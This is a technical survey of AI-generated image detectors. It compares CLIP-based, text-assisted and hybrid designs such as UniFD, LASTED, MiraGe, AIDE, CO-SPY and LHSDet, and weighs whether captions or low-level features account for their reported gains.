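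The error on real images stays at 5% in every case because the photographs are the same. Text could affect this error if the photographs changed too. Suppose that new subjects raised the scores of real images by 2 on average, and that text removed 64% of this rise. With the same thresholds, the detector would mislabel about 23% of the new photographs if it didn't use text and about 12% if it did.

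### Can a generated caption add information?

Since a captioning model sees only the image, its caption cannot add evidence about the image's origin. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) sets out. If W is the quantity of interest, X is the data, and someone computes Y from X alone, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here W is whether the image is real or generated, X is the image, and Y is its caption. The caption would not help a perfect classifier that had the image, however good the captioning model was.

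Real classifiers are far from perfect. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* argues that the inequality seems to clash with experience because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define a measure of information that accounts for the observer's limits, and show that computation can increase it. For example, the factors of a large number follow from the number, so they add no information in the traditional sense, but they are useful to someone who couldn't have worked them out.

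A caption can help a small classifier because the captioning model has already learned to recognise objects and scenes from a large set of images and texts. The two-layer network in ITEM or DE-FAKE can use its output without having to learn this itself. A larger classifier, or one with better image features, might benefit less.

The caption can also guide another model. Cazenavette and colleagues use a BLIP-2 caption when they run an image backwards through Stable Diffusion to recover the noise that could have produced it, then forwards to rebuild the image. Their detector examines the original, the noise and the rebuilt image together. In the example they show, the reconstruction fails badly without a caption and is much more faithful with one. They don't report the detector's accuracy without captions, so it is unknown how much captions help detection.

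A poster's description or the true prompt, by contrast, can contain new information. Such text can help even when it is useless on its own, like the captions that each photograph in the DE-FAKE tests shares with its generated counterpart. Suppose the shared caption mentions only a dog, but one of the two pictures also shows a bicycle. The unmentioned bicycle is weak evidence that the picture is a photograph. A caption generated from that picture may mention the bicycle, which would remove the clue. This may partly explain why DE-FAKE was usually less accurate with BLIP captions than with the original text.

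## Does the gain come from the text or from the pretrained image encoder?

When a hybrid detector beats an image-only one, the two often differ in more than the use of text. Sha and colleagues' result, for example, combines the effects of the text and of CLIP's pretraining. The gap is much smaller between ITEM and the image-only detector UniFD, which both use CLIP. Zhang and colleagues report that ITEM led by 1.71 points in average precision.

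Image-only detectors built on CLIP show how well the encoder works without text, and comparing hybrids that researchers have trained both with and without text shows how much the text adds.

### UniFD: CLIP features without text

UniFD, also called UnivFD or CLIPDetection, is the linear probe on frozen CLIP features that Ojha and colleagues introduced in 2023. They trained it on 360,000 ProGAN images and 360,000 photographs, then tested it on 19 sets of images that later became a standard benchmark, UniversalFakeDetect. Its accuracy averaged 81.38% overall and about 82% on images from diffusion models and an autoregressive model, which builds an image piece by piece. Conventional classifiers trained on the same data scored 53% to 58% on the diffusion and autoregressive images.

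The team also fine-tuned all the weights of CLIP's image encoder, but this did worse than ResNet-50, an older network. The table compares both with the nearest-neighbour version of the frozen detector, for which the team reported accuracy on real and fake images separately. None of the three detectors uses text.

| Image-only detector | Real accuracy | Fake accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, all weights trained | 99.50% | 30.20% | 64.73% |
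| CLIP encoder, all weights trained | 98.37% | 22.99% | 60.57% |
| CLIP encoder, frozen (nine nearest neighbours) | 92.56% | 75.95% | 84.25% |

CLIP's pretraining helped only when Ojha and colleagues kept the encoder frozen. Even then, accuracy improved only on generated images and fell on real ones. They attribute the benefit of freezing to a repeating frequency pattern that the training images share. Several GANs leave this pattern, but diffusion models do not. In their account, a network that can change all its weights learns to detect the pattern and labels everything else real.

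A better threshold would not have closed the gap. ResNet-50 averaged only 76.26% even when the team chose the best threshold for each test set separately, which no user could do.

A linear probe trained on the frozen features of latent diffusion images also reached an average precision of 97.32% on GAN images, compared with 60.17% for the conventional network.

With the same linear layer, CLIP's encoders outperformed two encoders trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Ojha and colleagues suggest that this may be because CLIP learned from a far larger and more varied set of images, and because a caption describes more of a picture than a single label does. If the second reason is right, text helps an image-only detector through CLIP's pretraining.

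### Ten examples and the right photographs

Cozzolino's detector, which needs only a handful of training images, is trained on captioned photographs and on images that a generator makes from the same captions. CLIP encodes all the images, and a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, learns to separate the real vectors from the generated ones. The classifier never receives the captions, which are used only to match the two classes in subject so that it can't separate them that way.

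The tests covered 18 generators. Trained on ten photographs and ten Latent Diffusion images, the detector ranked images from GANs and diffusion models well but did worse on images from commercial tools. With more training examples, its AUC on unseen generators was 0.06 higher than that of the best earlier detector, and 0.13 higher on compressed and resized images.

The choice of training images made a bigger difference than that. Cozzolino's detector had an average AUC of 0.885 when trained on MSCOCO photographs and Latent Diffusion images, and 0.727 when trained on photographs from LSUN, another large collection, and ProGAN images. On commercial tools alone, AUC was 0.805 with the first training set and 0.447 with the second, which is worse than guessing. Both versions used the same encoder and no text, so any comparison of hybrid and image-only detectors also has to use the same training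 images.

As the training set grew, the detector's AUC rose, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 often fell because the best threshold for new generators moved away from 0.5.

### How the frozen encoder has aged

UniFD does badly on newer generators. *MiraGe* took a version trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on equal numbers of real and generated images. Accuracy was 49.8% for OpenAI's Sora, 50.4% for FLUX.1-dev, 54.8% for DALL-E 3, 56.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 58.4% for Infinity. The threshold again explains part of the low accuracy, since average precision was still 85.5% for Infinity and 83.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. For Sora it was 44.2%, so changing the threshold would not have helped much.

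In *The Generalization Gap in Synthetic Image Detection*, Goria and Negri examined whether the encoder itself is out of date. They trained linear classifiers on several frozen encoders and tested them on two benchmarks. OpenFake contains images from recent generators such as GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4, and its training and test images came from the same generators. AIGIBench tests on both GANs and diffusion models, and they trained the classifiers for it once on GAN images only and once on both types. The table gives AUC.

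| Encoder | Pretraining | OpenFake | AIGIBench, trained on GANs | AIGIBench, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with text | 0.962 | 0.606 | 0.749 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.910 | 0.532 | 0.631 |
| Swin V2 | ImageNet labels | 0.926 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 0.904 | 0.552 | 0.584 |

CLIP's features still separate real images from the output of recent generators when the classifier is trained on examples of that output. But training on one type of generator no longer works as well for detecting the next. A small study by Ou (2025), *CLIP Embeddings for AI-Generated Image Detection*, is consistent with this. Ou retrained small classifiers on a fifth of a new 260-image set and reached about 85% accuracy on the rest.

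In the table, CLIP beat DINOv2 in all three tests, although the DINOv2 model was larger. But CLIP was also pretrained on nearly three times as many images, so the gap can't be attributed solely to the text in its pretraining data. Swin V2, which was pretrained with labels, did slightly better than CLIP after training on GAN images only.

### LASTED: text as a training target

LASTED, Wu and colleagues' language-guided detector, uses text only during training. Each training image has a main label, "Real" or "Synthetic", and a secondary label that describes it. In a simple version, the secondary label is "Photo" or "Painting", so an image might be labeled "Real Photo" or "Synthetic Painting". The final version uses a generated caption, such as "A photo of a beagle dog standing on top of a rug".

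Training moves each image's vector I towards the vector M of its main label. One part of the loss is

−log [exp(I · M / τ) / (exp(I · M_real / τ) + exp(I · M_synthetic / τ))]

where τ is a learned constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. This is an ordinary two-class loss in which the text encoder supplies the weights for each class. The words "Real" and "Synthetic" tell the network nothing that a 0 or a 1 would not. A second part of the loss works in the opposite direction and matches each label to its images. The secondary labels have a similar loss, with a tenth of the weight.

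Wu and colleagues trained the same large ResNet image encoder in several ways. The table gives average precision with a linear probe, averaged over three test collections: GAN images, a mix of photographs and paintings, and images from sharing platforms.

| Training method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classification, no text | 84.2% |
| Comparing images with each other, no text | 80.3% |
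| "Real" or "Synthetic" | 89.1% |
| The same, plus "Photo" or "Painting" | 90.0% |
| "Real" or "Synthetic", plus a caption | 93.4% |
| "Real" or "Synthetic", plus "A photo/painting of" and a caption | 94.3% |
| All of these words merged into one sentence | 85.6% |

The two main labels alone added 4.9 points. Since they carry no extra information, this gain must come from the change in training method. Captions added another 4.3 points, which is better evidence that describing the content helps. But merging the same words into one sentence removed most of the gain. Wu and colleagues think the encoder then learned to recognise content in general and became less specialised in telling whether an image was real.

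The form of the loss mattered about as much as the text. When the team kept all the text, average precision fell to 84.8% without the image-to-text part of the loss and to 85.7% without the text-to-image part, both close to the result without text. The choice of encoder also mattered. Three other encoder designs scored between 88.6% and 91.5% with the full text.

LASTED's lead over UniFD is a less useful measure of the text's effect because their image encoders also differ. LASTED starts with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and trains all of it, while UniFD keeps its CLIP encoder frozen. On the same three collections, UniFD averaged 85.7%, about the same as LASTED's encoder without text.

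### C2P-CLIP: captions with a tag

Tan and colleagues first asked why UniFD works. They used a captioning model to turn the CLIP features of a cat picture into text, before and after applying the weights from UniFD's classifier. The caption changed from "A cat laying on top of a wooden table" to "A picture of a street with a lot of different things". They conclude from such examples and from word counts that CLIP has no concept of real and fake, and that the classifier works by matching similar concepts. The evidence for this is weak, because the captioning model was built for ordinary CLIP features and may produce almost any text from altered ones.

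Their detector, C2P-CLIP, deliberately adds such concepts through the tags on its training captions. The team used "Biden" and "Trump" as well as "Camera" and "Deepfake". The two names have nothing to do with image generation, so the tags serve mainly as two distinct markers. Training freezes CLIP's own weights and adjusts the image encoder through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network.

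C2P-CLIP averaged 93.79% on UniversalFakeDetect, 12.41 points above UniFD. Tan and colleagues report this as the gain over "the original CLIP", but it doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because UniFD has neither the captions nor the LoRA training. The right comparison would be a version of C2P-CLIP with the same LoRA matrices and only the ordinary classification loss.

### MiraGe: two fixed phrases

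MiraGe keeps some text at test time, but it is the same for every image. The detector compares the image's vector with the vectors for "a photo of a Real" and "a photo of a Fake", and chooses the closer one. If h is the image vector and e_real and e_fake are the text vectors, all scaled to length one, the difference between the two similarities is

h · e_fake − h · e_real = h · (e_fake − e_real)

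The right-hand side is a linear classifier with weights e_fake − e_real. Once these weights are computed, the text encoder is no longer needed. The text therefore affects how MiraGe learns its classifier but provides no information about the image it classifies.

A method called "multimodal prompt learning" sets these vectors. It keeps both CLIP encoders frozen and inserts a few trainable vectors into the layers of the text encoder and, through a linear mapping, into those of the image encoder. An additional loss pulls images of the same class towards each other and towards their phrase, and pushes the two classes apart.

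After training on Stable Diffusion 1.4, MiraGe averaged 92.6% on GenImage, compared with 79.4% for UniFD. *MiraGe* attributes this partly to grounding visual features in text, but its ablations don't test that, because every variant includes text:

- The starting point, which adjusts only the text encoder, scored 85.4%.
- Adjusting the image encoder as well raised this to 88.7%.
- The loss that separates the classes raised it to 91.9%.
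- A store of vectors from earlier batches, which gives each image more examples to compare with, brought it to 92.6%.

The first gain came from extending the method to the image encoder, so if anything it is evidence for adapting the encoder. The wording also made little difference. On UniversalFakeDetect, the method scored 92.9% with "real" and "fake", 92.7% with "authentic" and "synthetic", and 92.5% with "original" and "generated".

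Chameleon, the set of generated images that fooled human annotators, is much harder. These are the results after training on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Detector | Real accuracy | Fake accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiraGe | 98.67% | 29.73% | 64.20% | 69.06% |
| UniFD | 41.09% | 74.97% | 58.03% | 55.62% |

MiraGe leads by 13 points in overall accuracy but by only 6 in balanced accuracy, because Chameleon has more real images than generated ones. The two detectors use the same CLIP encoder and make opposite errors. Without AUC figures, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better ranking and how much from the choice of threshold.

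### IAPL: prompts without words

Image-adaptive prompt learning (IAPL) uses no text at any stage, despite its name. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection via Image-Adaptive Prompt Learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) use "prompt" to mean extra vectors that they feed into CLIP's image encoder. Some of these vectors stay fixed after training. Others depend on the image, and IAPL derives part of them from low-level patterns in the image's most textured patch.

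IAPL also adjusts two of the vectors for each test image. It makes 32 views of the image, most of them random crops, and keeps the six with the most confident predictions. It then changes the vectors in two small steps to reduce

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the average probability, over the six views, that the image is generated. This quantity is highest at p = 0.5, which is where p ends up if some views point strongly to "real" and others to "generated". Reducing it pushes the views towards agreement. The final verdict comes from the most confident view.

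IAPL scored 95.61% on UniversalFakeDetect and 96.7% on GenImage. The text-trained C2P-CLIP scored 93.79% and 95.8%, and MiraGe 92.9% and 92.6%. So a detector can match or beat these hybrids without text if it adapts the CLIP encoder well enough. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports a higher average on UniversalFakeDetect, 97.3%, for a detector that blocks semantic shortcuts.

The IAPL ablations suggest that most of C2P-CLIP's 12-point gain could come from adapting the encoder. Adding small adapter layers and fixed learned vectors to the frozen encoder gave 91.83% accuracy on UniversalFakeDetect, 10 points above UniFD and 2 below C2P-CLIP. The adaptation methods differ, so the 2-point gap is only a rough guide to what the captions add.

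Accuracy on real images also changed a lot without any text. The adapter layers left it at about 87%, and the learned vectors then raised it to 96.79%, while accuracy on fake images fell from 91.28% to 86.87%. A hybrid that does better on real images than an image-only detector may therefore do so because its encoder was adapted differently.

Small leads may be unreliable when the scores come from different papers, because the same detector can score differently in each. DE-FAKE averaged 74.60% on GenImage in the comparison by Kang and colleagues, but its eight scores in *MiraGe* average 82.1%. *MiraGe* reports that average as 84.7%, which is the score for BigGAN alone.

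### What happens when only the text changes?

Few published tests remove the text while keeping the image encoder and training images fixed. LASTED provides one set of these tests, and InfoFD, the detector from Qin and colleagues, provides another. The table shows how much each kind of text changed the result, measured by average precision over LASTED's three test collections and by InfoFD's accuracy on GenImage.

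| Detector | Text in training | Without it | With it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASTED | "Real" or "Synthetic" | 84.2% | 89.1% | +4.9 |
| LASTED | Captions, on top of those labels | 89.1% | 93.4% | +4.3 |
| LASTED | All text in the final version | 84.2% | 94.3% | +10.1 |
| InfoFD | Each image's own prompt | 93.5% | 94.4% | +0.9 |
| InfoFD | Random characters | 93.5% | 95.5% | +2.0 |
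| InfoFD | One sentence per class | 93.5% | 96.5% | +3.0 |
| InfoFD | Running averages of text | 93.5% | 97.8% | +4.3 |

With the encoder held constant, training with text added between 1 and 10 points. Only part of this gain comes from what the text says about the picture. In LASTED, captions added 4.3 points more than bare class labels, but Wu and colleagues report only one figure per version, so the variation in these results is unknown. In InfoFD, the images' own prompts added 0.9 points. That difference has a standard error of about 1.7, based on the variation between three runs, so the true effect could easily be zero. InfoFD's full gain of 4.3 points is about three standard errors above zero.

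Even these tests don't fully isolate the effect of the text's meaning, because removing the text also removes the part of the loss that uses it. Replacing the text with random characters avoids this problem because it removes the meaning but keeps that part of the loss.

Changes that involve no text can have larger effects. Freezing CLIP's encoder instead of retraining it raised UniFD's average accuracy by 21 points. Better training images raised Cozzolino's average AUC by 0.16. IAPL's changes to the image encoder added 11 points over its own baseline. The measures and test sets differ, but the encoder and its training seem to matter more than the text for detectors that use text only in training.

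When a detector also receives a text about each test image, it is still unclear whether the gain comes from that text or from the pretrained image encoder. Sha and colleagues removed the prompt only from a network that had been trained with it, and all of ITEM's tests included the caption.

### The missing experiment

A clean test of this design would use one frozen CLIP encoder, one set of training images and one small classifier that takes an image vector and a text vector. Researchers would train a separate classifier for each of four kinds of text, and use the same kind in testing:

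- **Absent:** every image gets the same constant text vector, which keeps the size of the classifier unchanged.
- **Shuffled:** every image gets the caption of an unrelated image.
- **Generated:** a captioning model describes every image, real or generated.
- **Original:** each photograph keeps its human caption, and the image generated from that caption shares it.

The difference in performance between no text and generated text would show how much generated text helps a user who has only the image. The difference between generated and original text would show how much more the true prompt adds. If shuffled text worked as well as original text, the match between picture and text would not matter. Generated captions also need to be tested with a text-only classifier, because a captioning model may describe real and generated images in recognisably different ways.

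To support the claim about generator shift, text has to help more on new generators than on the one used in training. The extra benefit is

(accuracy with text − accuracy without) on new generators − (accuracy with text − accuracy without) on the training generator

In DE-FAKE's MSCOCO results with original text, this is 22.1 − 4.5, or about 18 points. The experiment would show how much of those 18 points remains when both detectors use CLIP. The results should include AUC, and accuracy on real and fake images separately at a threshold chosen on the training generator.

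It would also need about 50 runs of each version to detect a 1-point effect at two standard errors, if results varied between runs as much as InfoFD's did without text (a standard deviation of 2.5 points). That many runs is feasible because the encoder is frozen, so researchers could compute the image and text vectors once and retrain only the small classifier.

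## Does combining semantic and low-level image features work better than either alone?

Hybrids such as AIDE and CO-SPY combine semantic features with low-level image features rather than with text, because the two kinds of feature may fail on different images.

### Do the two kinds of feature fail on different images?

Low-level traces vary between generators, and compression or resizing can erase them. Semantic features survive compression because a compressed image still shows the same objects, but they miss subtle traces in images with plausible content. A detector that uses both could rely on one when the other fails.

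The evidence is fairly consistent that compression hurts low-level detectors more than semantic ones. Cheng and colleagues, who developed CO-SPY, trained two detectors of each kind on Stable Diffusion images. When they tested them on images with JPEG compression at quality 75 to 95, the low-level detectors lost about 17 percentage points and the semantic ones about 2. *Align, Don't Blend* (2025) reports a similar pattern for images resized twice.

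The evidence on new generators is mixed. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, low-level detectors averaged about 85% on uncompressed images from old and new generators, while semantic detectors fell to around 50% on the latest ones. The team's explanation is that nearly all generators leave similar traces when they enlarge a small internal representation into a full-sized image. In *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains*, Amanzadi, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025) argue instead that low-level traces change as generators evolve, and that detectors relying on them soon go out of date.

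Some detectors that use low-level features handle a new generator much better than others. Yan and colleagues, who built AIDE, compared detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. F3Net, which looks for frequency patterns, scored 99.9% on that generator and 50.1% on Midjourney. PatchCraft, which compares the pixels of detailed and plain patches, scored 89.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 79.0% on Midjourney.

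The AIGI-Now benchmark tests the two kinds of feature separately. Its "pixel" images keep their original content but have altered pixel statistics. Its "semantic" images show implausible content, and heavy processing hides their low-level traces. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, which introduces LHSDet, reports results for detectors trained on one generator and tested on eight others. As expected, UniFD, the linear probe on CLIP features, did better on the semantic images (96.86%) than on the pixel images (87.77%). NPR, a low-level detector, was expected to do better on the pixel images, but it scored about 54% on both.

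How much a combination can gain depends on how often both detectors miss the same image. Suppose that each catches 70% of generated images and mislabels 5% of real ones, and that the combination labels an image generated if either detector does. If their errors are independent, the combination catches

1 − (1 − 0.70)² = 91%

of generated images. If they always miss the same ones, it still catches only 70%. The rule also accumulates false alarms. With independent errors, the share of real images labelled generated rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

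AlignGemini, the detector from *Align, Don't Blend*, uses this either-or rule. One branch is a vision-language model trained only on images with obvious semantic errors, and the other detects pixel artefacts. Most hybrids instead join the two sets of features and train a classifier on them.

### AIDE: CLIP and selected noise patches

AIDE processes an image in five steps:

1. It cuts the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes each patch as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine.
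2. It gives each patch the score G = Σₖ 2ᵏ Σ log(|x| + 1), where the inner sum covers the wave strengths x in frequency band k. There are six bands, and each counts twice as much as the one below it, so patches with fine detail score highest.
3. It keeps the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring patches, enlarges them and applies fixed filters that bring out their noise. One ResNet-50 network encodes the noise of the high-frequency patches, and another encodes that of the low-frequency ones.
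4. A version of CLIP encodes the whole image.
5. AIDE averages the patch features, joins them to the CLIP features and passes the result to a small classifier.

Yan and colleagues trained AIDE on ProGAN images and tested it on AIGCDetectBenchmark, which covers 16 generators. They also trained versions of AIDE without some of its features.

| Features | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| High-frequency patches | 76.09% |
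| Low-frequency patches | 75.24% |
| Both kinds of patch | 76.70% |
| CLIP | 75.26% |
| CLIP and high-frequency patches | 80.69% |
| CLIP and low-frequency patches | 84.20% |
| All three | 92.77% |

AIDE, which combines semantic and low-level features, scored 16 points higher than the better of its two components did alone. But each component scored lower than an existing detector that uses the same type of features. PatchCraft scored 89.31% with only low-level features, and UniFD scored 78.43% with only semantic features from CLIP. AIDE's gain over PatchCraft was 3.5 points.

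AIDE also did badly on some generators that CLIP features handle well. On GauGAN images, the CLIP-based UniFD scored 99.47%, the low-level detector PatchCraft 71.58% and AIDE 73.25%. UniFD and AIDE use different versions of CLIP, but the result suggests that a classifier given semantic features won't necessarily use them when the low-level ones fail.

AIDE scored 86.88% on GenImage, 4.6 points above PatchCraft. On the harder Chameleon set, it scored between 58.37% and 65.77%, depending on the training images. Labelling every image in that set real would score 57.09%.

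Very light JPEG compression (quality 95) cut AIDE's lead over UniFD on AIGCDetectBenchmark from 14 points to just over 1. AIDE's accuracy fell from 92.77% to 75.54%, while UniFD's fell from 78.43% to 74.10%. AIDE was about as accurate on compressed images as its CLIP branch was on uncompressed ones, so compression may have destroyed nearly everything the noise features added. Blur reduced AIDE's accuracy less. Under the mildest blur tested, AIDE scored 81.88% and UniFD scored 70.31%.

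### CO-SPY: stronger branches and learned weights

Cheng and colleagues found little benefit in joining two existing detectors. They combined the low-level features of NPR with the semantic features of UniFD and retrained the classifier. On compressed images, its accuracy was roughly the average of the two detectors' scores. Their own detector, CO-SPY, therefore strengthens both types of feature before combining them.

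The semantic branch uses a newer CLIP encoder, which stays frozen. To reduce overfitting, training mixes the vectors of real and generated images:

v = (1 − δ) v_real + δ v_generated

The target score for the mixture is δ, so a vector that is 70% real and 30% generated has a target of 0.3. This added about 3 points.

The low-level branch uses a ResNet-50 to examine how an image's original pixels differ from those that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder rebuilds. Many generators end with a similar decoding step, and Cheng and colleagues argue that its traces are smoother than upsampling traces and survive compression better. Some older diffusion models work directly on pixels and have no such step. On three of these, the low-level branch scored about 70% and the semantic branch about 80%.

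To combine the branches, CO-SPY computes one weight from each set of features, α for the semantic features and β for the low-level ones. It multiplies each set by its weight, joins them and applies a linear classifier:

v = [α v_semantic, β v_low]

During training, it sometimes sets one of the weights to zero, so that the classifier can't rely on a single branch.

Half of the roughly 236,000 training images were MSCOCO photographs, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the other half from MSCOCO captions. On compressed images from 22 generators, CO-SPY averaged 87.06%, compared with 76.47% for UniFD, the best of the other detectors. On generated images collected from five online sources, CO-SPY averaged 77.41% and UniFD 62.84%.

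The team compared several ways of combining the branches on 14 of the generators.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Low-level branch alone | 76.10% |
| Semantic branch alone | 83.63% |
| Features joined without weights | 81.19% |
| Average of the two branches' scores | 84.26% |
| CO-SPY | 87.67% |

Joining the two sets of features without weights worked worse than using the semantic branch alone. CO-SPY's full method scored 4.0 points higher than that branch on average, but about half of the gain came from one generator, Latent Diffusion, where the semantic branch scored 66.07%, the low-level branch 58.19% and CO-SPY 95.04%. Training on both sets of features evidently added something that neither branch had alone. The average gain on the other 13 generators was 2.1 points.

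The semantic branch alone scored higher than the full CO-SPY detector on three generators: Stable Diffusion XL and two versions of Playground v2. The gap was largest on the 512-pixel version of Playground v2, where the semantic branch scored 72.85% and CO-SPY scored 64.86%. The low-level branch scored 58.10% on those images, little better than chance, but CO-SPY's learned weights did not exclude it.

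CO-SPY withstands compression better than AIDE. On the 22 generators, JPEG compression reduced CO-SPY's accuracy by 4.4 points and AIDE's by 10.5. On AIGCDetectBenchmark, AIDE scored higher than CO-SPY on uncompressed images (92.77% against 87.75%) but lower on compressed ones (73.08% against 79.76%). Cheng and colleagues write that they trained both detectors on the same Stable Diffusion images, but the two uncompressed scores are identical to those published for versions trained on ProGAN, so it is uncertain which training data the AIGCDetectBenchmark comparison used.

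### DySy-Det: a diffusion model as the second source

Another hybrid gets its low-level signal from a diffusion model's attempts to remove noise. *DySy-Det* (Jin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts CLIP's image encoder with LoRA and records which parts of the image the encoder weights most. It then adds noise to a compressed version of the image and has Stable Diffusion 1.5 predict that noise. The detector uses the prediction errors in the parts the encoder weighted most. It also measures how well the predicted noise matches the true noise at three noise levels, because the team expects a closer match for generated images.

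After training on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the adapted CLIP encoder alone averaged 84.85% on GenImage, and the full detector, which adds prediction errors and noise matches, averaged 93.02%. Adding just one of these signals to CLIP produced most of the gain, with scores of 90.45% for prediction errors and 91.92% for noise matches.

This comparison holds the CLIP encoder's design constant, so it is good evidence that the diffusion signals help. But those signals come from a model closely related to the generator that supplied the training images, and GenImage includes Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the similar Wukong. The average therefore can't show how much of the gain would carry over to very different generators. Under the heaviest JPEG compression tested (quality 50), DySy-Det fell slightly behind UniFD.

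### FusionDetect: two general-purpose encoders

Amanzadi and colleagues asked whether a hybrid needs hand-built noise filters. Their detector, FusionDetect, uses two frozen encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, and the researchers expect it to capture finer structure and texture. They join the two encoders' vectors and train a four-layer network on the result. FusionDetect uses no text and no special processing of noise or frequencies.

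The training set held 30,000 real and 30,000 generated images. The generated images all came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 but covered a wide range of subjects and styles. The team also retrained several competing detectors on the same data. The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks. SSP is a low-level detector that examines small patches.

| Detector | GenImage | ImagiNet | Chameleon | Mean |
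|---|---|---|---|---|
| FusionDetect | 83.03% | 83.23% | 76.32% | 80.86% |
| SSP | 93.34% | 77.99% | 59.64% | 76.99% |
| AIDE | 88.51% | 69.23% | 59.63% | 72.46% |
| LASTED | 73.14% | 74.10% | 69.31% | 72.18% |
| UniFD | 73.42% | 71.74% | 64.56% | 69.91% |

FusionDetect had the best mean accuracy because its accuracy was more even across test sets. On GenImage alone, it would rank below at least five other detectors: SSP, which beat it by 10 points, AIDE, NPR, and the published versions of LASTED and DIF.

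FusionDetect's training data was partly related to the benchmarks. It included samples from GenImage and ImagiNet, and images generated from prompts that the team derived from Chameleon. Some test images also came from the two generators used to make training images. The retrained competitors had the same advantage, so the ranking is reasonably fair, but the scores probably overstate how well FusionDetect would do on unfamiliar subjects. On OmniGen, the team's own benchmark of 12 recent generators, FusionDetect averaged 97.38% and the next best detector averaged 92.90%.

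JPEG compression also had little effect on FusionDetect. Its accuracy fell from 80.91% on the original images to 80.45% at JPEG quality 50, while AIDE's fell from 74.49% to 64.77%. FusionDetect's second general-purpose encoder therefore avoided the main weakness of AIDE's noise features.

Combining the encoders improved the score by only about 2 or 3 points in ablation tests. Together they scored 80.92%, while the better encoder alone scored 77.81% in one table and 78.81% in another. The tables also differ on which encoder was better. Even the smallest version of DINOv2, paired with CLIP, reached 79.21%.

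### LHSDet: adding captions and a language model

LHSDet, released in August 2026, adds generated captions to semantic and low-level features. Its low-level branch divides the image into patches at full resolution, because shrinking an image destroys fine texture. Fixed filters extract noise from each patch, and small trainable layers look for unusual relations between neighbouring pixels. The semantic branch shrinks the whole image to 384 by 384 pixels and encodes it with SigLIP2, a newer image encoder than CLIP that was also trained on images paired with text. LHSDet adapts this encoder to detection using LoRA.

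The detector combines the branches by cross-attention:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q comes from the vector that describes the whole image, K and V come from the patches, and d is the length of the vectors in K. The formula compares the whole-image vector with every patch and averages the patch features, giving more weight to the closest matches. LHSDet then adds this average to the whole-image vector.

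Next, BLIP-2 writes a caption, and LHSDet places it in a question that ends "Is this image real?" A small language model, Phi-3-mini, receives the image features and the question. LHSDet doesn't generate a written answer. It takes the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", written z_Yes and z_No, and computes the probability that the image is generated:

p = exp(z_No) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No))

Because p is a continuous score, users can adjust the threshold.

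*Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* describes LHSDet, a detector trained on only 2,000 photographs and 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3. The 11 test sets covered that generator, seven others, and generated images from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. LHSDet averaged 96.41%, compared with 86.56% for UniFD. Its lowest score was 85.33%, on Midjourney v6. AEROBLADE, which needs no training and measures how much an image changes when an autoencoder rebuilds it, scored 91.48% there but averaged only 83.48% overall. Each test used at most 300 images per class, so a score near 85% has a margin of error of about 3 points.

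AIDE, which also combines both kinds of feature, averaged 61.73%. It scored 97.83% on Stable Diffusion 3 but no more than 75.5% on any other set. With so few training images, its two noise networks may have overfitted to the one generator.

| Version of LHSDet | Average | Midjourney v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.41% | 85.33% |
| Without captions | 94.29% | 77.00% |
| Without low-level branch | 90.30% | 71.50% |
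| Without SigLIP2 branch | 58.73% | 49.33% |

The low-level branch added 6.1 points on average and the captions added 2.1. On Midjourney v6, they added 14 and 8 points. But the Midjourney v6 score is also sensitive to other design details. Replacing cross-attention with another way of combining the branches lowered it to 80.00%, while the average fell by only 1.2 points. Captions are also slow to produce. BLIP-2 takes about 2.4 seconds per image, and the rest of the detector takes less than 0.2 seconds.

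The choice of image encoder had a larger effect than either addition. In a version with a different language model, Vicuna, LHSDet averaged 95.23% with SigLIP2, 86.17% with CLIP and 78.46% with DINOv2. The CLIP version had the low-level branch, the captions and a language model, but it did no better than UniFD, which averaged 86.56% with CLIP features alone. LHSDet's 10-point lead over UniFD therefore seems to depend heavily on SigLIP2.

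### Is the gain larger than from any second encoder?

FusionDetect is a useful comparison because its second source of features is another strong encoder, DINOv2. If low-level features are especially useful, adding them to a semantic encoder should help more than adding DINOv2 does. The table shows how much each detector gained from its second source of image features.

| Detector | Added to the semantic encoder | Before | After | Gain (points) |
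|---|---|---|---|---|
| FusionDetect | DINOv2 | 76.0% or 77.8% | 80.9% | 3.1 to 4.9 |
| CO-SPY | Autoencoder differences | 83.6% | 87.7% | 4.0 |
| LHSDet | Noise and neighbouring pixels | 90.3% | 96.4% | 6.1 |
| DySy-Det | Diffusion noise predictions | 84.9% | 93.0% | 8.2 |
| AIDE | Noise in selected patches | 75.3% | 92.8% | 17.5 |

Combining semantic and low-level features worked better than using the semantic encoder alone in all five cases. CO-SPY gained about as much as FusionDetect, while LHSDet and DySy-Det gained somewhat more. The detectors used different training images and test sets, so differences of a few points mean little. LHSDet also used captions both before and after the features were combined. Only AIDE gained far more than FusionDetect, and it measured that gain on uncompressed images.

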